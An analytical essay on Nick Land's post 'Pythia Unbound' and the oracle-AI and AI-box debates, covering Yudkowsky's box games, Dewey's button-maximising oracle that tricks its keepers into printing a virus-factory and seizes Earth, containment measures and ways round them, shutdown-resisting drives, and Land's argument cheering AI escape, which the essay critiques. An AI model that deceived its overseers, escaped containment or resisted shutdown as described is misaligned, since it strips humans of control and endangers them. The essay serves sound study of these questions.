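# "Pythia Unbound": Nick Land's reply to the idea of a boxed oracle AI

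## Oracle AI, the box and Friendly AI

"Pythia Unbound" is a short post by the English philosopher Nick Land on his blog, *Outside in*. Land retells a story about a superintelligence, a machine far more capable than any human mind, whose makers want it only to answer questions. The machine escapes their control, and Land cheers it on. He calls the machine Pythia, the title of the priestess at the oracle of Delphi. The background, which Land describes only briefly, is a dispute that had run online since at least 2002 over whether people could keep such a machine harmless by confining it and letting it only talk.

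The LessWrong wiki, part of a forum that hosted much of the dispute, has an entry titled *Oracle AI* that defines an oracle as a superintelligent system that only answers questions and has no ability to act in the world. It credits the name to the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 15*, summarised the types that Bostrom set out in his book *Superintelligence*. A genie carries out a command and then waits for another, while a sovereign acts on its own in pursuit of long-range objectives. The attraction of an oracle is that, if asked for a bridge, it would produce a blueprint that engineers could study, correct or throw away, whereas a genie would build the bridge.

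Most proposals also involve boxing, which means confining an AI so that it affects the world only through a narrow, supervised channel, such as a text terminal. The term "oracle" refers to the AI's job rather than its confinement, but people often assume that an oracle is boxed and conflate the two ideas, as the wiki entry *Oracle* notes. In *Thinking inside the box*, Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom (2012) reviewed the available methods of control, including physical security and attempts to program the system to do nothing but answer questions. They concluded that an oracle might be safer than unrestricted AI but "still remains potentially dangerous". Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had long taken a harsher view.

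### The AI-box experiment

Yudkowsky argued that a box would not be enough, because somebody has to read the AI's answers, and a mind faster and better than its reader could talk that reader into letting it out. People tended to reply that they could simply keep saying no, so in 2002 he turned the disagreement into a game. According to his page about the experiment, two people meet in a private chat channel for at least two hours. One plays the AI and the other plays the gatekeeper, who alone can release it. If the gatekeeper does not release the AI, the AI player pays a small sum.

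Yudkowsky played the AI against Nathan Russell in March 2002, with $10 at stake, and against David McFadzean that July, with $20. The only agreed rules in either game were secrecy and a minimum time. He wrote a full protocol afterwards and says he had followed the AI's half of it in both games. Under that protocol, the AI player may use any argument, honest or not, but may not offer the gatekeeper anything real or make threats outside the fiction. The gatekeeper must release the AI deliberately, so being tricked into typing the words doesn't count. The gatekeeper may respond with logic, illogic or flat refusal, and may drop out of character, but must keep talking until the minimum time is up. If the gatekeeper asks for a cure for cancer, the AI player may declare that the AI has supplied one and decides the result of any test on it. Neither player may reveal anything except the outcome unless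 both consent.

Yudkowsky (2008) reported in *Shut up and do the impossible!* that both gatekeepers let him out. He played three more games against people who had offered to pay him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them, winning the first and losing the next two. He then stopped because he disliked the person he became when he was losing.

The results are decent evidence against the claim that prompted the game, but poor evidence for anything more exact. The first two gatekeepers had said that they could hardly imagine, or could not imagine, any words that would change their minds, and a human found some. But three releases in five games would fit a true rate anywhere from about 15 to 95 percent even if the gatekeepers had been a random sample, and they were far from one. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only people who advocated boxing and could not imagine giving in, yet by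 his own account the later opponents were mostly curious. They also stood to lose thousands of dollars, while Russell gave up only $10 to release an imaginary AI. Yudkowsky's worse record in the later games may mean that real stakes make gatekeepers harder to persuade, but three games are too few to tell.

The secrecy makes these results harder to judge. Yudkowsky wanted it because anyone who read the winning argument would say it would never have worked on them. That is a reasonable concern, but the secrecy also stops outsiders from learning why the argument worked. Some onlookers suspected that the results were faked. He has said only that there was no clever trick and that he "just did it the hard way", and he calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". Others have since played the game, and in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost* a player reports another release,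 with much the same limits as evidence. The standard rules also allow only one gatekeeper. Yudkowsky suggested that others try a version with a committee, which is surely closer to what a careful laboratory would use.

### The view from inside

The game tests persuasion by a human. To illustrate the gap between a human and a superintelligence, Yudkowsky wrote a story, *That Alien Message* (2008), in which humanity takes the place of the boxed AI. It imagines an Earth where the average IQ is 140. One night the stars begin to change brightness, one each second, in a pattern that encodes binary data. The first burst lasts about a month and a half, and the next comes ten years later. Scientists spend the gaps working out what sort of universe the pictures in the data show, and by the third picture they have most of its physics. Millennia later, people realise that the senders are slow, rather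 dim beings with tentacles who are trying to teach them the word "rock", and that their own universe is very probably a simulation on the senders' computer.

The humans decide to get out. They hide how clever they are, study the aliens' psychology from the little they can see, and wait a million years for a way to reply. Then they win the aliens' trust, gain access to their network and acquire the means to act in the outside world, without the aliens ever suspecting anything. From the first conversation to the end, this takes three alien days, or half a billion human years.

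Yudkowsky's stated moral concerns how much a mind can learn from limited evidence. Defenders of the box point out that a limited supply of data limits what a mind can learn, and he agrees: one new bit can be expected to eliminate at most half of the remaining hypotheses, weighted by their probability. But the first picture alone contains 4,194,304 bits, and a few hundred halvings are enough to single out one hypothesis from more candidates than there are atoms in the observable universe. Redundancy makes the number of useful bits considerably smaller, but the limit is still far above anything human scientists reach. Restricting an AI's information is therefore a weaker precaution than it sounds.

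As an argument about real machines, the story depends on Yudkowsky's stipulations about the speed ratio, the dimness of the keepers and humanity's discipline in following one plan for aeons. It does not describe an AI that runs only slightly ahead of its overseers. The story shifts sympathy very effectively, so that the reader wants the humans to get out and hardly notices that the aliens have so far done nothing worse than condescend to them. Yudkowsky meant this as a warning to would-be keepers, whereas Land would extend the sympathy to the machine.

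### Why answering takes goals

The humans in that story have plans of their own, but a defender of oracles can reply that a question-answering machine need not have any. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Dreams of Friendliness*, traced this reply to an illusion. Someone who is asked "What time is it?" and says "7:30" feels no goal at work, yet the answer depended on a highly developed brain, a watch that somebody had bought, and the skill of turning one's head to look at it. A superintelligent oracle would do an immense amount of such hidden work. Almost none of the outputs its hardware could produce are correct answers to a hard question, so to find one it must choose which information to gather, which lines of thought to follow and how to improve its own code. Yudkowsky did not mind if people refused to call this a goal, so long as they granted that "the optimization pressure has to be there".

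That pressure could also lead an oracle to act beyond the question it was asked. More computing power makes for better answers, so, as LessWrong's entry explains, an oracle might conclude that the best way to answer a hard question is to turn all the matter outside its box into a computer, which would kill everything alive. Yudkowsky's example is a universe filled with tiny users asking questions that are quick to answer.

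The most doubtful step in Yudkowsky's argument is the move from searching among answers to planning in the world. A program can search very hard within one narrow space and never represent anything beyond it. Luke Muehlhauser included such systems in a taxonomy of oracles, which he based on an old draft by Daniel Dewey, whose oracle story Land later retold. The taxonomy separates oracles with goals from tools, such as a predictor that takes in a body of data and returns probabilities for what comes next. People have raised worries even about tools like this, because predictions influence those who read them. Still, Yudkowsky's argument is strongest for a system that directs its own inquiries and rewrites its own code, which he thought superintelligent answers would require.

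Designers might instead try to forbid side effects. Yudkowsky had heard the suggestion that an oracle's utility function, the rule by which it scores outcomes, should assign minus infinity to any effect on the world outside the approved channel. But thinking is a physical process, and even a spinning hard drive exerts a gravitational pull on its surroundings. Chaotic physics can magnify such tiny disturbances into large ones. Every option therefore carries some probability *p* of a forbidden effect, and its expected score is *p* × (−∞) + (1 − *p*) × *u* = −∞, however high the answer's value *u*. Since all the options score the same, the rule can't choose between them. Yudkowsky admitted that he had picked a silly version of the proposal. The serious difficulty is specifying which effects count, because "the way the programmers meant them" is not a category that exists in nature.

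He argued that a safe oracle would need nearly all the work its supporters hoped to avoid, not that nobody could build one. In a comment under the post, he suggested calling it a "Friendly Oracle AI". Another commenter objected that relying on people to act on an oracle's advice is slow, so its owner might lose to a rival who let an AI act directly. Someone else replied that if researchers could cooperate on anything safer, they could also agree to build only oracles. Neither had evidence about which outcome was more likely.

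### Getting the goals right first

If people can give in to the system and nobody can list everything it must not do, safety has to come from its goals. Yudkowsky's Friendly AI programme aimed to build a superintelligence that has, and keeps, goals that are good for humans. Such a system would foresee the consequences of its answers and reject plans that would deprive people of something they value. Yudkowsky thought a partial list of human values would not be enough, because an AI that aimed only at happiness might replace humanity with creatures content to spend their lives in little jars.

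The goals have to be right from the start because a capable system would probably resist having them corrected later. The argument for this begins with the distinction between terminal goals, which an agent wants for their own sake, and instrumental goals, which it wants because they help it achieve other goals. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) uses this distinction to state two theses. According to the orthogonality thesis, more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any terminal goal. Bostrom's examples include a superintelligence that wants only to make as many paperclips as possible. By intelligence he meant skill at prediction, planning and fitting means to ends, so a reader can accept the thesis and still believe that true wisdom brings goodness. He allowed for exceptions. For example, a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid might not stay intelligent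 for long. He also noted that the thesis is about what is possible, and does not imply that engineers could easily give a machine any goal they liked.

Bostrom's other thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that agents with very different terminal goals will tend to pursue the same instrumental ones. He was building on the AI researcher Steve Omohundro, and these shared instrumental goals often go by the name of Omohundro drives. Omohundro (2007), in *The Basic AI Drives*, defined drives as tendencies "which will be present unless explicitly counteracted". Four of them matter here, and the paperclip maximizer shows how each arises:

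- Self-preservation: a machine that someone has switched off makes no paperclips.
- Resources: matter and energy can become paperclips, or factories for making them. Human bodies are matter too.
- Self-improvement: a cleverer machine finds better ways to make paperclips.
- Keeping its goals unchanged: a machine that came to prefer staples would make fewer paperclips, so by its present standard the change is a loss.

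An AI could do all this without malice or an ambitious goal. Bostrom imagined an agent that wants exactly 32 paperclips. After making them, it could use further resources to count them again and again, since each check makes success slightly more certain and uses up nothing it values. Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, used the example of a chess robot that resists being switched off, and remarked that a clever enough system would treat any barrier to improving itself as another problem to solve. Omohundro (2016), in *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, reduced the point about off switches to a sentence his nine-year-old nephew could follow, and recalled that some listeners had screamed when they heard the point.

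Omohundro allowed for exceptions, since an agent might rewrite its own goals to make a threat of retaliation credible or to save storage space. Bostrom added that people sometimes knowingly change their goals, as when they decide to have a child whom they expect to love later for its own sake. He also denied that every agent wants more intelligence. The sea squirt larva, for example, swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself and digests part of its own brain. Land rejects the view behind these exceptions, that intelligence is worth having only as far as the terminal goal requires.

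An oracle fits the same pattern. If its terminal goal is to give correct answers, more hardware would help it, while an off switch or a programmer who wanted to adjust the goal would threaten it. An oracle that understood its situation would have reasons to leave the box even though nobody had given it freedom as a goal.

### Nick Land

Land, born in 1962, came to these questions from continental philosophy. He taught at the University of Warwick, where in the 1990s he and Sadie Plant were leading figures in the Cybernetic Culture Research Unit (CCRU), a group that mixed philosophy with cyberpunk and the occult and gradually moved away from the university. He is now closely associated with accelerationism, a term the critic Benjamin Noys coined for a line of thought going back to the philosophers Gilles Deleuze and Félix Guattari. In Land's version, capitalism and technology form a self-reinforcing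 process that humans cannot and should not restrain. He explains this in *A Quick-and-Dirty Introduction to Accelerationism* using terms from control engineering. A thermostat uses negative feedback to push a room back towards a set temperature, whereas commerce and industry stimulate each other in a positive feedback loop that has no set point and grows for the sake of growth. "Mankind is its temporary host, not its master," he writes. In 2013 Nick Srnicek and Alex Williams tried to build an anti-capitalist accelerationism, which Land dismisses because, he argues, whatever really speeds the process up is capital by definition. He wrote about artificial intelligence in this spirit on *Outside in* (xenosystems.net, now offline), alongside the anti-democratic politics of what he called the Dark Enlightenment.

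## What "Pythia Unbound" says and where its story comes from

Land took both his story and the name Pythia from *Omens*, a 2013 Aeon essay about human extinction by the journalist Ross Andersen. The essay describes a visit to Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom founded in 2005 to study the long-term fate of civilisation. Much of it concerns asteroids, supervolcanoes and the apparent absence of life among the stars. The oracle appears in Andersen's conversation over tea with Daniel Dewey, a research fellow who specialised in machine superintelligence. The institute had hired Dewey, a former Google software engineer, a year after he sent Bostrom an unsolicited paper on choosing the motivations of intelligent agents.

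Andersen introduces the idea himself. He thinks no rational community would hand its civilisation over to an AI, and few would build a genie. But he thinks someone might one day consider it safe to build a computer cluster whose only tool was a small speaker or a text channel. He then traces Bostrom's word "oracle" back to Delphi and mentions Pythia by name. Land's title adds "Unbound" to that name, presumably as an echo of *Prometheus Unbound*, Shelley's verse drama about the Titan who gets free of his chains.

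### Dewey's button

Dewey's oracle is a reinforcement learner, a system that learns to act in whatever ways bring it reward. People press a button on its side whenever it gets an engineering problem right, and its goal is to maximise the number of presses "over the entire future". Its designers expect it to do this by answering correctly, but it could also get the button pressed in other ways.

At first the oracle behaves well. When people ask it how to build a flying car, it adds safety features they hadn't thought of. It may lengthen human lives and get people into space, so they consult it more and tell it more about the world. Then they ask for a cure for a rare disease, and the oracle gives them a gene sequence for a virus that will supposedly attack the disease and leave the rest of the body alone. When they print the sequence, they get a microscopic factory that the oracle controls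 with sound, presumably through its speaker.

From then on, the oracle can make any technology it wants. It converts much of the Earth into machines that protect the button and press it as many times per second as possible. It also lists threats to future presses, with humans probably at the top. Later it might deal with asteroids and the eventual expansion of the Sun.

Dewey gave no numbers, but we can use invented ones to see why the oracle would rebel, and why it would wait first. Suppose people press the button ten times a day, and a machine could press it a thousand times a second, or 86.4 million times a day. If a failed rebellion meant no more presses, a rebellion with a one-in-a-million chance of success would still get the oracle about 86 presses a day on average, compared with ten if it kept obeying. But if fifty years of good behaviour would raise that chance to one in two, the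 oracle should wait, because fifty years is a trivial part of a future that lasts billions of years. Engineers often make reinforcement learners give less weight to distant rewards. Such an oracle would not care about the Sun, and it might rebel too early and fail, but it would have much the same motive to try.

The story assumes that a system trained with a button will come to want the button pressed, which training by reward does not guarantee. Dewey's wider claim doesn't depend on this assumption. He told Andersen that "the strong realisation of most motivations is incompatible with human existence". The danger again comes from the drive for resources, since an AI seeking them might take no more account of people than builders take of an ant colony.

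### Strengthening the box

Andersen then tries to make the box more secure. He imagines sealing the oracle in a vault deep under a mountain in Alaska, surrounded by explosives and a Faraday cage, which blocks electromagnetic signals. It may answer only "yes" or "no", so it cannot promise a guard riches or a cure for his sick child. Its keepers make sure it can't send Morse code with its cooling fans. They might also reset it after each question so it cannot make long plans, or run it in a simulated world to see whether it tries to manipulate simulated handlers.

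These precautions would help somewhat. An oracle limited to "yes" and "no" could not give a gene sequence in a single reply. Each letter is one of four, so specifying it takes two answers, and a virus of 10,000 letters would take 20,000. Keepers who wanted a cure badly enough might still ask all 20,000 questions, and they would be no better able to recognise the factory at the end.

Dewey's reply concerns resetting the oracle. The oracle needs information about the world to answer questions, and some of that information could reveal its forgotten past. It might notice that people are using technologies that, as far as it can judge, they could not have invented alone. It might also wonder why they are switching it on only now, when they have been able to build an oracle for years. If it guessed that they had reset it many times, it could start leaving messages in the world for its future selves.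 Dewey said that anyone hoping to deceive a superintelligence would need a concrete technical understanding of why it would not see through the deception. His point is that keepers should not rely on a plan just because they cannot see how it would fail. He did not show that nobody could have the technical understanding he described.

### The post and its versions

The Future of Humanity Institute noted the essay's popularity on its own website. The blog kottke.org reprinted Dewey's whole story in *Will technology help humans conquer the universe or kill us all?*, calling it "the most harrowing thing I've read in months". Land read the same story but sided with the machine.

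Land's post must be later than the Andersen essay it answers. That essay had appeared by 27 February 2013, when the space blog Centauri Dreams discussed it in *Bostrom* (2013), so "Pythia Unbound" can hardly be much older than that. At least two books reprint selections from Land's blog. *Xenosystems Fragments* (2023) gathers posts that survived the blog's deletion, and Passage Press's *Xenosystems* arranges its selection by theme. There is also an online compendium, whose compiler cut and reworded the posts for readers used to plainer prose. Its copy of "Pythia Unbound" is undated and gives a fair outline of the post, but it is a poor guide to Land's wording.

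In that reworded copy, the post opens by retelling Dewey's story in two short paragraphs. The retelling keeps the button, the helpful beginning, the disguised virus and the converted Earth, but omits the flying car, the journeys into space and the list of threats with humans at the top. The oracle guards its button against every danger, as far ahead as the expansion of the Sun, but the killing of people is left out. The compiler may have made that cut. Land's applause comes straight after the retelling, and the omission makes it sound more light-hearted.

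Land then asks whether it would necessarily be bad for an intelligence explosion to break free of human control. An intelligence explosion is a process in which an AI improves its own intelligence, which makes it better at improving itself further. Dewey's story doesn't require one, because his oracle is clever from the start and its technology is what suddenly grows. Land's shift to an intelligence explosion is easy to miss, but it prepares for the answer, in which the growth of intelligence is the whole attraction.

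He addresses his answer to the machine, which he calls Bostrom's oracle, although the story is Dewey's. He cheers it on as he might a friend, urging it to throw off its utilitarian restraints, ignore the button, raise its own intelligence and rebuild the solar system as computing machinery, because he thinks unworthy fools have had charge of the Earth for long enough. "Utilitarian" is an odd word here, since utilitarians judge actions by how much well-being they produce, and Dewey's oracle counts button presses. The word would better fit another example in *Omens*, an AI told to maximise human happiness that decides the best method is to put heroin in everyone's blood. Land may be treating the two machines alike because each serves a quantity that somebody else chose for it.

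After the message, Land returns to Andersen's essay and borrows most of what follows from it. He quotes Dewey's remark that the builders of an oracle are caging "a very powerful, very intelligent system that is your enemy". The demand that the cage's illusions be perfect comes from Andersen, who compares the vault to the cave in Plato's allegory, where prisoners take shadows on a wall for the real world. The passage on the speed of machine thought also comes from Andersen, who imagines a machine that works out all of evolutionary theory and cosmology within microseconds and goes on to scientific revolutions that humans could not absorb. The reworded copy reads as Land's own speculation. It changes microseconds to seconds and adds a phrase about the machine raising itself to ever higher levels, whereas Andersen wrote only about discoveries.

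Dewey's word "enemy" suits Land's purpose because Land invites readers to side with the AI, as they might with a prisoner. According to Andersen, Bostrom preferred to think of an AI as a force of nature, like a hurricane, which is strong but indifferent. That comparison gives readers no reason to take sides. Dewey's oracle is also indifferent, and removes people only because they might interfere with the button.

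Land ends the post by asking, rhetorically, whether anyone has ever put the cosmic case for human extinction more lucidly. He is joking at the expense of Andersen's essay, which reports Bostrom's argument that preventing extinction matters more than any other humanitarian project, because extinction would kill everyone alive and also rule out descendants who might number in the trillions. But Andersen also mentions that a successful civilisation might build a "Jupiter brain", a vast structure designed to think the deepest possible thoughts until the end of time. Land's solar system of computing machinery is much the same thing without the humans.

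The closing remark is incomplete as an argument. The passage about speed supports the claim that a machine could think far beyond human limits. It gives a reason to prefer that thinking to the people it would replace only if intelligence matters more than anything else. Land believes it does, but he argues for this view in other posts.

### Two different machines

Dewey's oracle and the one Land addresses would behave alike for a long time. Both would seek more hardware and better designs for their own minds, and either might take the Earth apart to get them. But the terminal goal of Dewey's machine is button presses, so it would increase its intelligence only while doing so brought more presses or made them more secure. Land wants a machine whose terminal goal is intelligence itself, and which regards the button as a useless leftover from its makers.

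If each machine found a change to its own code that would make it much cleverer but leave it with no interest in the button, Dewey's machine would reject the change, just as the paperclip maximizer would reject a preference for staples, while Land's would accept it. Dewey's machine would fill the solar system with button-pressing equipment and defences for it, and Land's would fill it with computers that design better computers.

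The orthogonality thesis fits Dewey's story because it allows a mind of any intelligence to keep a goal as trivial as having a button pressed. It would also allow a machine that had wanted intelligence for its own sake from the beginning. But it gives no reason to expect the change Land calls for, in which a machine that wants button presses becomes clever enough to see that they are beneath it. His advice is terrible by the machine's own goal, because a machine that ignored the button would lose every future press it might have secured.

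The purpose of the message to the machine is therefore unclear. The oracle needs no encouragement if intelligence frees itself from imposed goals as it grows, and otherwise encouragement won't help, because an oracle devoted to its button has no motive to listen. The message makes more sense as Land asking human readers to take the machine's side, since they could still decide whether to build it and how hard to try to contain it.

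### The same broken box

The reworded copy does not mention Yudkowsky, his AI-box games or *That Alien Message*, so readers must make any comparison themselves. The comparison is useful because Dewey's oracle takes over the planet by a trick that would not have counted as a win in the games. People ask it for a cure and make what it tells them to make, without ever deciding to let it out. A gatekeeper who could refuse every plea for freedom would not prevent this unless they also refused to use the oracle's answers. *That Alien Message* is closer to Dewey's story, since its captives also escape by first winning their keepers' trust.

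Yudkowsky and Land both expect the box to fail. Yudkowsky concludes that the machine's goals must be right before anyone switches it on, while Land concludes that people should welcome the escape. The box's failure does not settle the matter for either of them, because whether an escape is good or bad depends on what kind of machine gets out.

On Dewey's account, Land would have little to celebrate either. The escaped machine would turn the Earth into a fortress around a button, and would stop becoming more intelligent once extra thought no longer brought extra presses. Someone who valued intelligence above everything would have the same reason as Yudkowsky to worry about a machine's goals before releasing it, and would disagree with him only about which goals to install. Land can skip that work only if a sufficiently intelligent machine would abandon the button without anyone's help.

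## Land's argument that intelligence cannot be tied to a fixed goal

In other posts on *Outside in*, Land argues that a growing mind won't stay bound to a goal that came from outside it ("Against Orthogonality") and that nobody should want it to ("Will-to-Think").

In "Against Orthogonality", quoted in Malcolm Pollack's *Of Machines and Monkeys* (2017), Land describes the view he opposes as the claim that values are "transcendent in relation to intelligence", so that a mind's thinking serves its values but never produces them. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis is weaker, since it concerns only what is possible. Land would have to show that a superintelligence with an arbitrary goal is impossible to refute that thesis, but he needs to show only that such a mind is unlikely to arise or last to make his own forecast plausible.

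### Drives that come with intelligence

Land begins with the Omohundro drives, which his opponents also accept. He lists self-preservation, efficiency, resource acquisition and creativity among them, and concludes that these drives "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

Land's conclusion that intelligence cannot be tied to a fixed goal doesn't follow from the drives. Pollack, who finds the drives themselves irrefutable, gives the example of someone who wants to drive to Akron and therefore has to get a car. That person needs the car only for the trip, and would no longer need it if a friend offered a lift. Defenders of orthogonality likewise say that a paperclip maximizer would seek hardware only as a means of making paperclips.

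Land's list also leaves out the drive to keep one's goals unchanged, which is the hardest to reconcile with his argument. He knew about it, since a summary of *Anthropol*, his 2015 lecture course, includes it among the basic drives. If these drives come with intelligence, an intelligent system has a reason to resist the change of goals that Land expects.

In another post, "Stupid Monsters", Land argues more directly that thinking happens only when something drives it, so a mind can't become very intelligent unless it wants to think. This is plausible, but the mind could still want to think as a means to some other goal. A paperclip maximizer might spend billions of years improving its mind and start making paperclips only near the end, when further thought would no longer raise the total.

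Land has a better case if the machine has several parts. One simple part might score possible futures by the number of paperclips in them, while the parts that model the world and make plans keep getting cleverer. The clever parts might then develop their own aims and learn to work around the scorer, much as people use contraception to work around an urge that evolved to produce children. People who fear AI also take this possibility seriously. The machine would no longer be tied to paperclips, but it would pursue the clever parts' aims instead, and intelligence need not be one of them.

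### Where final values come from

Land's next premise is that "Nature has never generated a terminal value except through hypertrophy of an ..." Hypertrophy means overgrowth. Loyalty, for example, presumably helped our ancestors survive in groups, and people now value it even when it leads to their deaths. Pollack thinks the premise may well be true and extends it to altruism, justice and love.

But the premise only explains how a value arose, which doesn't settle what its owner wants now. Parental love may exist because it spread genes, yet parents who learn this don't start treating their children as a means of spreading genes. Land himself allows that the overgrown value has become terminal. If nature can turn loyalty into a terminal value, a training process might do the same with paperclips or button presses.

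Land also says that looking outside nature for "sovereign purposes" has no prospect of success. Pollack calls this a statement of faith, because Land can't know it. He also argues that Land would gain little by being right, because people in a world without any higher purpose could choose whatever goals they liked, including the health and happiness of human societies. Nothing would oblige them to choose intelligence. Land calls such human concerns "monkey business", and Pollack declares himself "with the monkeys". The orthogonality thesis also doesn't need a purpose outside nature, since a goal stored in a machine's memory is as much a part of nature as the rest of the machine.

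In "Stupid Monsters" Land cites evolution's failure to keep human minds devoted to reproduction as further evidence, and adds that Moses had little more success with commandments. Yudkowsky uses the same evolutionary failure to argue that engineers will struggle to give an AI the goals they intend. The evidence supports both of them in showing that a process that shapes a mind may not produce the goals it selected for. It gives less support to Land's further claim about what minds pursue once they escape those goals, because some people have forgone having children for mathematics, but others have done so for money, comfort or God.

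### Whether a fixed goal loses the race

Land's remaining premise is that a mind devoted to improving its own intelligence will outcompete one that serves an outside goal. His argument depends mostly on this premise, because it could be true even if all the other objections succeed. Minds might be able to have arbitrary goals and defend them fiercely, but still lose to minds devoted to improving their own intelligence.

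The pseudonymous writer lumpenspace (2026) defends this version in *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*. He or she concedes that a brilliant paperclip maximizer is possible and that superintelligence need not be kind to humans, and denies only that such a machine is likely once minds modify themselves and compete.

An invented example helps to test the claim. Two agents each grow at 50% a year, continuously compounded, so after *t* years each is e^(0.5*t*) times its original size. If one diverts 5% of its growth to paperclips, its rate falls to 47.5%. Its rival then leads by a factor of e^(0.025*t*), which is about 1.65 after 20 years and 148 after 200, so even a small diversion leaves an agent far behind if the race is long enough. But if the paperclip agent makes no paperclips until the race is over, it also grows at 50% and keeps pace with its rival.

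lumpenspace replies that postponement has costs of its own. The agent must keep its idea of a paperclip coherent while its understanding of physics changes, and must refuse changes to itself that would make it more adaptable. It must also go on treating the goal as final after learning that it was an accident of training. If all this took 1% of its growth, the postponing agent would trail by a factor of about 2.7 after 200 years. But the cost need not grow with the agent. If it is a fixed amount, such as the effort of storing a definition and checking new designs against it, it soon becomes trivial for an agent that doubles in size about every seventeen months. Nobody has measured which is nearer the truth. A mind devoted to intelligence would face similar costs, since it would have to decide what counts as intelligence and refuse changes that made it bigger but duller.

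Competition may not favour intelligence. A commenter on the essay pointed out that ants do very well without much of it, and suggested that huge numbers of simple, fast-copying programs might beat a few highly intelligent ones. The reply was that ants are not competing with people for control of the future, and that people could change the ants' surroundings faster than ants could adapt. That answers the point about ants, but software that needs almost no resources to copy itself and adopts useful techniques from its rivals could adapt much faster than ants do.

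The race could also end early. Suppose the agent that diverts 5% starts ten times as large as its rival. The rival needs about 92 years to catch up, and meanwhile the leader may find a way to disable it. The winner would be a singleton, an agent powerful enough to suppress all competition. lumpenspace calls this the real crux and answers that a singleton can't retire, because it must repair itself, police its descendants and watch for threats it cannot fully model. It would therefore have to stay intelligent, but it could do so in order to make paperclips, and no competitor would be left to penalize it for that goal. The essay accepts that a singleton which locked in such a goal early would make its view "much less comforting".

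### Gandhi and the two pills

"Will-to-Think" concerns what a mind should choose, and Land builds it around a thought experiment by Yudkowsky in which someone offers Gandhi a pill that would make him want to kill people. Gandhi refuses because he doesn't want people to die and foresees that he would kill them if he took the pill. The example shows why an agent with any goal would normally protect that goal.

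Land thinks this makes the matter too easy, and imagines offering Gandhi a different pill. It would "vastly enhance his cognitive capabilities", but it might change what he wants, perhaps radically. Gandhi can't predict how, because only someone who has taken the pill could follow the reasoning behind the change. Land calls the desire to take it the will-to-think, and says this is the real problem facing Friendly AI. A Friendly AI must become far more intelligent than its makers while keeping the goals they chose when they understood much less. Land regards that as putting a greater mind in the service of a lesser one.

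Land argues for the pill by asking whether people trust anything more than intelligence to show them what they ought to do. He thinks that anyone who answers yes contradicts themselves, since they need intelligence to reach that answer. "We cannot, of course, agree to think about it without already deciding," he writes. He adds that those who refuse the pill will lose to those who accept it, and ends by saying that "what we really want, is Pythia," the machine from "Pythia Unbound."

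The charge of contradiction is weak. Gandhi uses the intelligence he has to consider the pill, but this doesn't commit him to acquiring more whatever the consequences. A person can think carefully about whether to take a drug that speeds up thought and sensibly decline it. Land's question also assumes that whoever wakes up after the pill will still be looking for the right thing to do. Greater intelligence would help that person find it only if they still cared about it, and Land has stipulated that they might not. The warning that refusers will lose repeats the argument from competition. It could give Gandhi a reason to take the pill to protect people, but that reason would come from his present values.

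Land treats the choice as either/or, but Gandhi has other options. He could look for a pill with milder side effects, or increase his intelligence in small steps and stop if he disliked the direction. He could also spend some years working out what it would mean for his values to survive before deciding.

Land's defenders can reply that those years of thought would change Gandhi's values anyway. People who study ethics for a long time often reach views that would have surprised them earlier, and the philosopher Peter Singer rejects much of ordinary morality on reflection. This is a fair objection to freezing human values as they are. But some people reflect on ethics and keep the values they had. Those who change can usually say which argument persuaded them and whether they are glad of it, whereas Gandhi has to accept the pill's changes without knowing what they will be.

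Yudkowsky also left room for human values to grow considerably. His idea of coherent extrapolated volition was, roughly, that an AI should aim at what people would want if they knew more and had thought for longer. His disagreement with Land is therefore about whether human beings should remain the starting point.

### Taylor's middle position

Jessica Taylor, who used to work at Yudkowsky's institute, disagrees with both sides about how intelligence relates to goals. "Orthogonal" means at right angles, and Bostrom pictures a graph with intelligence on one axis and goals on the other, where a mind can sit anywhere. Land speaks instead of a diagonal. In *The Obliqueness Thesis*, Taylor (2024) restates this as the claim that final goals tend to converge to a single point as intelligence increases, and rejects it. She also rejects Yudkowsky's strong form of orthogonality, which holds that building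 an intelligent agent with a given goal is no harder than computing the goal itself. She thinks greater intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge.

One of her arguments concerns consistent preferences. Suppose an agent prefers apples to pears, pears to plums and plums to apples. A trader can charge it a penny for each swap and repeat the cycle until the agent runs out of money. Very intelligent agents would tend to remove such loops from their preferences, while agents with little computing power can't find them all. Intelligence and preferences are therefore correlated, which is evidence against strong orthogonality. But a perfectly consistent agent can still prefer paperclips to everything else, and this counts against Land's view.

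Another argument is that a goal refers to things in the agent's picture of the world, and learning can replace that picture. For example, someone who wants to stay the same person, and believes this means keeping the same atoms, has to decide what they care about once physics has undermined that belief. Researchers have looked for a general way to translate old goals into a new picture, but Taylor finds their proposals unsatisfactory. She thinks paperclips are a natural goal for a mind of roughly human intelligence, but become less natural as a mind understands matter better.

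She also shows that behaviour alone does not separate an agent's beliefs from its values. In the standard model, an agent chooses the action *a* with the highest sum of *P*(*w*) × *U*(*a*, *w*) over all possible worlds *w*, where *P*(*w*) is the probability it gives to *w* and *U*(*a*, *w*) is how much it values the result of *a* in *w*. If we double the agent's probability for every rainy world and halve the value of every result there, the products stay the same. Rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to one changes every action's total by the same factor, so the agent still makes the same choice. Beliefs surely change as a mind gets cleverer, so if nobody can separate them from values, it's hard to insist that the values alone stay fixed. Taylor considers this weaker than the argument from consistency, because someone could reply that an agent's values and one part of its beliefs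 are independent of its intelligence, and that only the rest of its beliefs change as it reasons.

These arguments count more against the strong thesis than against Bostrom's. A goal that is unnatural for a superintelligence may still be possible, and an engineer might define paperclips in terms of atoms from the start. Taylor guesses that intelligence and values lie about three degrees apart, which is almost Land's diagonal, though she admits that it's unclear what the number measures. Even in her metaphor, two lines that diverge by three degrees are more than five metres apart after a hundred metres, and the gap keeps growing.

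The practical consequences may be closer to those of Yudkowsky's view. In a comment on Taylor's essay, Wei Dai, a long-standing participant in these debates, argued that if superintelligences can end up with different values and only some match ours, then alignment (giving AI suitable goals) matters as much as ever. Taylor compares the situation to steering a boat in a current, which requires both allowing for the current and using the rudder.

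### Predicting the winner and wanting it to win

Land predicts that minds devoted to intelligence will prevail, and he welcomes that result. When critics object that an AI with only the Omohundro drives would doom humanity, he answers that this is no argument against his view being true. He is right that the objection doesn't refute his prediction, but by the same reasoning, the truth of the prediction wouldn't make the outcome good.

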